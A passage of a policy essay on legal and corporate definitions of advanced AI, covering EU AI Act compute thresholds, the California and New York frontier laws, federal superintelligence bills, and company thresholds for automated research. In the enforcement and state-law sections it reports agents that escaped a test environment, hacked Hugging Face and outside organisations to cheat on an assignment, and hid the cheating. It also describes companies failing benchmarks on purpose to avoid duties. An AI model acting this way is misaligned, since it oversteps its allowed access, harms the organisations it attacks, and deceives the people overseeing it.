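The phrase "the most advanced" also leaves unclear how many models it covers. Read strictly, it could cover only the leading model and any that equal it. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, suggests choosing a reference model and checking whether others match it. The proposal would combine scores on about six benchmarks by principal component analysis, and update the benchmarks and the reference model every six months.

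The example uses GPT-4o as the reference model, but regulators would make the actual choice, which would largely determine which companies have extra duties. If GPT-4o were still the reference at the end of 2026, almost every new model from a leading company would qualify, whereas very few would if regulators picked the leading model at the time.

Benchmarks would also give companies an unusual incentive to score low, because a low score would save them work. To reduce testing, Hobbhahn and colleagues would exempt a model if it did badly on individual benchmarks, so a company might need to fail only one on purpose. They suggest measures against this. Private benchmarks might help with the separate problem of leaked questions.

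The AI Act requires the European Commission to adjust the 10²⁵ threshold when necessary. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), only a handful of companies were then developing models with systemic risk. As training runs grow, more models will cross the threshold without being among the best, which is a reason to raise it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since a leading model may need less compute. The Act's text as of July 2026 still had the original figure.

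### Correcting the number's mistakes

A provider whose model crosses the threshold, or will cross it, must notify the Commission within two weeks. At the same time, it can use actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission also advises the provider to describe the training data, the tools the model is likely to use and how much text the model can handle at once.

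The provider must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider can't rely on safeguards it has added, because the Commission regards those as ways of managing a risk that still exists. If the provider succeeds, the extra duties end, but it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also "designate" a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the criteria, which begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and compute. A model's impact can count as well as its abilities. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a further study for the Joint Research Centre, which proposes using a model's number of users, so a mediocre but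 very popular model could qualify. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

These two procedures are unlikely to work equally well. A company with a weak model above the compute threshold has good reason to show that the model is weak, but a company with a strong model below the threshold has little reason to report it, so the Commission has to find the model itself or wait for an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission lists 60 experts on this panel, including Hobbhahn and two of Burden's co-authors, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo, so people who proposed alternatives to compute also advise on classifying models.

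### The case for a crude number

The main advantage of compute is that a company can estimate it before training begins, whereas benchmarks require a trained model. A company planning the large model would know months in advance that it would cross 10²⁵ FLOP, and could prepare its security and tests during training. Even a finished model may take time to understand. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, notes that people may understand a model's full range of abilities better once it is on the market.

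The Commission also wanted a rule that many companies, including small ones, could check easily. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one figure, and a company can't lower that figure by telling the model to do badly on a test. The company could still hide a training run or report a false figure. The study of compute thresholds in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters as ways to detect this.

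Hobbhahn and colleagues consider their benchmark method potentially more robust than a compute threshold, because a compute figure doesn't reflect the quality of the training data. That seems right for a finished model, though regulators could use compute to decide which models to examine more closely and test results to decide which of those keep the extra duties. The Act's procedure for contesting the presumption already allows something like this. But nobody is obliged to test models below the compute threshold in the same way. Requiring companies to report unusually strong benchmark results, whatever the compute, would bring more of those models to the Commission's attention.

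### The first enforcement cases

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. A company can also be fined for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation, according to a lawyer quoted by The Next Web. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reported that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies by early September.

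The first serious cases concern incidents at two laboratories. In July OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's account of that report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

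The public argument has been about the exemption for research, not about whether these models were general or advanced enough. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the exemption appears twice, in the definition of a general-purpose model and in the article on the Act's scope. Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't apply to either incident, because both happened during testing before release.

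The two main replies are that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that a model attacking another organisation's computers is no longer in a purely artificial setting. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets out. But the companies had not chosen to test their models in the real world, and it is uncertain whether an accident turns an artificial test into a real-world one.

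The Commission replied that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market. Under its 2025 guidelines, internal use already counts if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. This may be why the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations based there. MLex reported a later incident in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website, which would make a European connection easier to show.

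The guidelines also count a model's life from the start of its main training run, and providers are expected to manage systemic risks from then on. This supports the view that a company can break the rules before releasing a model. But the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so this reasoning is harder to apply to a model that never reaches the market.

The Commission told MLex that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He argued that the risk begins when a technology becomes available, whether or not the public can use it. He also said the Act would need updating if the exemption covers such escapes.

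To settle this dispute, lawmakers would have to change the event that starts the duties. A better definition of generality would not be enough, since a model can be as capable the week before its release as the week after. Providers may already have to notify the Commission before training ends, so one option would be to start the security and containment duties at the same point, even for a model the company never intends to sell.

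By early December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it could open one that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would directly test how far the exemption extends.

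## Capability thresholds in American laws and company safety policies

Whether European rules cover a model that escapes during testing depends largely on when the model counts as on the market. California's and New York's AI laws avoid much of that problem because they apply to a company once it starts training a large enough model. Neither law mentions AGI. Lawmakers in Washington have used the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" more freely, sometimes without defining them.

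### Two state laws that avoid the word

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier models", defined as broadly trained models that can be adapted to many tasks and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The count includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's heavier duties but neither state's.

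The heaviest duties fall only on "large frontier developers", companies whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A smaller company that trains an equally large model mainly has to publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents.

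New York's RAISE Act originally covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing, and defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 the state replaced the text with one that copies California's main definitions almost word for word.

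| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million | The same |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Review of definitions | Yearly recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027 | Yearly report from 2028, with any recommended changes |

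The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must register by that date. Illinois has since passed a similar law.

Both numbers are easy to check, but they can miss a dangerous model. Suppose a new company earns nothing in 2026, then trains a frontier model and takes in $3 billion in 2027. It would not count as a large developer until 2028, because the test uses the previous year's revenue. A company could also build a very capable model with less than 10²⁶ operations, since compute is only a proxy for ability. California's legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

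### What counts as a catastrophe

Both states define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
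- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

An earlier version of SB 53 defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but legislators merged this into the definition of catastrophic risk, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law therefore defines the risk by the harm a model might cause, and leaves large developers to decide which capabilities would make that harm likely.

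The numbers make the definition look more precise than it is. If a model helped thousands of criminals steal $2 million each, the losses could exceed $1 billion, but a court would have to decide whether this was a single incident. "Expert-level" is vague in the same way as many definitions of AGI, because experts differ and nobody has specified which expert to use as the standard. A danger outside the three categories, such as a chatbot that made large numbers of people delusional, probably wouldn't count.

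The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much a legal definition can depend on its qualifying phrases. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. If nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, only one part of California's definition of a "critical safety incident" could apply. That part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

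OpenAI could argue that a hacking exercise is meant to bring out this kind of behaviour. The state could answer that the exercise tested hacking skill, not deception, and that the agents had left the test anyway. The state seems to have the better argument on that point, but it would still have to show that the risk had materially increased. A precise compute threshold settles whether the law covers the model, but it doesn't resolve this dispute.

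### Federal texts that use the words

Congress has once used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a law without defining it. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) reproduces the part of the annual defence act that created a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI. The section uses the term four times, but its list of definitions includes "innovation ecosystem" and not AGI.

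An earlier bill, in the copy on congress.wiki, defined AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Lawfare, a publication on national security law, confirms that the final act left this definition out. The omission seems unlikely to do much harm, because the committee only studies trends, proposes policy and reports to Congress by the end of January 2027. Nothing in this section of the act rewards or penalizes a company when AGI arrives. A vague term may even help, since a committee told to plan for one exact definition could ignore a dangerous system that fell just outside it.

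Two bills on superintelligence are more important. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing advanced models. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence on the day that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and presented it, as *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, three weeks later with Representative Greg Casar. The table quotes the first bill and the sponsors' summary of the second.

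| | Hawley and Blumenthal | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|
| Human standard | "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" | The same |
| Breadth | "across most domains or tasks" | "across a broad range of domains or tasks" |
| Other conditions | Must also work alone for long stretches, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that escape control | None, though a system able to disempower humanity counts by itself |
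| What triggers the main duties | More than 10²⁶ operations | The definition itself |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison |

Both definitions include systems that only "match" people, so they are closer to what most researchers call AGI than to superintelligence. News reports left this out. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes one that "exceeds human cognition across domains". A reader of either report would expect the ban to concern a future machine.

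Judging by its September test results, Astra matches or exceeds an ordinary adult across what most people would call a broad range of tasks, but it probably doesn't match the best specialist in each field. The bill's summary doesn't specify which humans to compare a model with, so someone could face prison for developing a model that was already on sale when the sponsors presented the bill. The sponsors presumably didn't intend this, since Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

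Astra is harder to classify under the Hawley and Blumenthal definition. "Most domains or tasks" is a higher standard than "a broad range", and nobody has a list of domains to count. Whether Astra works "effectively for long stretches" depends on how often it has to succeed. The condition about self-modification contains "potentially", "could" and "plausibly", so almost any agent that writes code might meet it. But a wrong classification would have little effect on a developer, because the bill uses compute to decide who has to take part. It uses superintelligence to tell officials what to study, including options as drastic as nationalisation.

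The Sanders and Casar bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to deceive humans. Unless the full text narrows the phrase, the ban would cover GPT-4.5, which passed a five-minute Turing test but which few people consider close to superintelligence.

The word "superintelligence" has since acquired another meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Trump had said that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. On 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion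 among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies still wrote "AI".

In a government memo, "super intelligence" could now refer to a spam filter, while Congress is debating a bill to ban superintelligence. This ambiguity does no legal damage as long as each law defines its own terms. It would matter if Congress again used such a term without defining it, as it did with AGI in the defence act.

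### Company thresholds for automated research

California and New York require each large developer to define thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The companies' own policies therefore contain the capability tests that the state laws leave out. One of the most important tests is for AI that can do AI research, because such a system might improve itself faster than people could check the results.

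The wording below comes from the 2025 versions of three companies' policies. It may no longer bind them, because companies revise these policies and Anthropic replaced its own in February 2026, but it shows how the three companies tried to define the same danger.

| Company | Lower or first threshold for automated research | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |
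| OpenAI | A model has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
| Google DeepMind | A model can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at a comparable cost | Councils inside the company |

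Anthropic's threshold was about replacing a person, OpenAI's about helping one, and Google DeepMind's about replacing a whole team without spending much more. A model that made every researcher far more productive but still needed constant direction could cross only OpenAI's threshold, so it might need extra safeguards at one company and none at another.

Each comparison also leaves room for judgement. An entry-level researcher at Anthropic may be exceptional by the standards of most universities, and the threshold rises if the company becomes more selective in hiring. "Fully automate" could mean every task, or every task that matters. If a model did 95 of a junior researcher's 100 monthly tasks, and a colleague did the other five in an afternoon, a manager might say the job had been automated, while a strict reader would say the threshold was still some way off.

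The companies had further thresholds for faster progress. Anthropic's concerned "effective" computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The company estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, and set the threshold at two years of such growth in one:

35 × 35 = 1,225

or roughly a thousandfold increase. OpenAI's equivalent was a major improvement between models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months, with a "superhuman research-scientist agent" as an alternative sign. Google DeepMind's required AI progress to be "substantially accelerating" from historical rates.

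If progress ran at three times its earlier pace, it would meet Anthropic's threshold, which requires a doubling, but not OpenAI's speed threshold, which requires a fivefold increase. Under Google DeepMind's wording, the result would depend on what its councils consider substantial. The three companies also use different periods for comparison, so agreeing on the current speed of progress would not settle whether each threshold had been met.

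State law gives this wording some force. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These fines may encourage companies to write vaguely, because a prosecutor can far more easily prove that a model scored above 80 per cent on a named test than that it "substantially" accelerated research. Both states require a company to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, so a company that replaced a numerical threshold with a vaguer one would at least have to explain why.

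### Acting without knowing whether a model has crossed

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had crossed a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses that threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use such weapons. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 per cent.

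The word "significantly" is too vague to settle whether that is enough. Someone with a better plan on paper would also still have to build a working weapon. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the danger as it had for earlier models, so it applied the stricter safeguards without determining that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included filters for a narrow set of questions about weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model.

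A simple calculation explains why this can be sensible. If p is the chance that a model is dangerous, L the harm that safeguards would prevent, and C their cost, then the safeguards are worth having when

p × L > C

If the harm would be 50 times the cost of precautions, a chance above 2 per cent is enough to justify them. Anthropic didn't need a sharp definition of "significantly", because it only had to agree that the chance was not negligible. OpenAI reasoned similarly in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definite evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

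Automated research has been harder to handle this way. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better software around it. But their estimates of how much it raised their own productivity varied more than twentyfold, from 30 to 700 per cent.

Such a survey is weak evidence, because the sample was small and the employees had an interest in the model's release. But it did ask people who know what a junior researcher does all day, which no benchmark captures well. Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule the threshold out with confidence. It had already promised that, for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, it would write the kind of risk report that crossing the threshold would require, so the exact definition mattered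 somewhat less. But precaution works best when the safeguards are easy to adopt, and a company that would have to delay its best model for months has a much stronger reason to decide that the model does not quite meet the word "fully".

### Two measures of automated research

By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both published figures on how much research their models did. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, estimated that the company's agents had completed 46 per cent of certain research tasks unaided in October. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August.

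| | OpenAI's 46 per cent | Anthropic's 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| What it is a share of | Tasks that people handed to agents and that would take a person two to four hours | All the company's AI research and development work |
| What counts | The agent finished without help | Claude led the work, under human supervision |
| Earlier figure | 23 per cent in March | Under 1 per cent in February |

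The larger number does not mean that OpenAI has automated more. Its figure leaves out tasks that researchers kept for themselves, probably including many that they expected an agent to fail. If they handed over half of their tasks of this length, agents completed

0.5 × 0.46 = 0.23

or 23 per cent of the total. Success rates also varied a great deal by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. If all the tasks were of these two types, moving from an even mix to one with four monitoring tasks in every five would raise the overall rate from 52 to 68 per cent, with no change in the agents.

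Anthropic's figure covers more of the company's work, but it can rise without Claude replacing anybody. Suppose people lead 740 projects, and Claude then leads another 260 that would not have been worth attempting without it. Claude now leads 26 per cent of the 1,000 projects, although people lead as many as before. The estimate also relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and those ratings might be based on too loose a definition of leading.

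Neither figure would show whether a threshold in the 2025 policies had been met. Work under human supervision is not full automation of a researcher's job, and finishing 46 per cent of half-day tasks is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a three-month project. OpenAI's threshold was about impact, so the company would need to compare what its researchers achieve with the agents with what they achieved in 2024. The labels "intern" and "mid-career research engineer" don't form a scale, even though the first sounds more junior, because a million tireless interns might have more impact than one good engineer for each researcher.

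Sarma and colleagues suggest a trigger that looks easier to apply. Governments would rethink plans based on slow progress if AI systems "substantially automated" more than 50 per cent of AI research. Anthropic's share rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, and at that rate it would pass 50 per cent in February 2027. But the share could still be close to zero if work that humans supervise doesn't count as substantially automated, so the choice of definition affects the result more than several months of progress.

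### Precise rules and broad ones

The argument for precise thresholds is strongest where the penalties are heavy. Developers can work out before training whether a model will exceed 10²⁶ operations, but they can't know whether a jury will think it matches humans across "a broad range" of tasks. American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what is forbidden, so they could strike down the ban because of its wording. Hochul made a milder version of this point in her complaint about the first RAISE Act.

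Broad wording covers dangers that nobody listed. The loss-of-control category in the state laws, for example, doesn't specify how a model must escape or what it must do next. A list written in 2023 might well have left out a thousand agents coordinating to cheat on a test. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' approach similarly, arguing that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up and that mandatory transparency is the right place to start.

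A law can combine the two kinds of rule by using a number to determine which companies must test and report, and broader wording to determine what they must look for. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill and the state laws roughly follow this design. The Sanders and Casar bill uses the broad definition for both purposes and makes violations punishable by prison. Its sponsors could keep the ban but require the proposed federal department to publish the tests, the human comparison group and the pass mark before anyone could be prosecuted.

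Companies could tighten their thresholds in the same way. Anthropic could give a model a random sample of the tasks it assigns to new researchers, have some new researchers do the same tasks, and ask outside experts to grade the results without knowing who produced them. A rule that the model must match the new researchers on 95 per cent of the tasks would be slightly arbitrary, but two honest graders would be much more likely to agree on whether the model had met it. The test would still miss a model that was bad at a junior researcher's job but very good at finding better training methods, so the company would also need a general duty to report surprises.

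California has a limited procedure for keeping its definitions up to date. Each year, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions of a frontier model and the two kinds of developer, but not of catastrophic risk, and it can only recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change the definition of a "large developer" directly, according to another analysis by the California State Assembly. The department has to consider whether companies can tell in advance that a definition covers them, how simple it is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute and revenue thresholds meet all three criteria fairly well, but companies would find it hard to tell in advance whether a capability threshold covered them.
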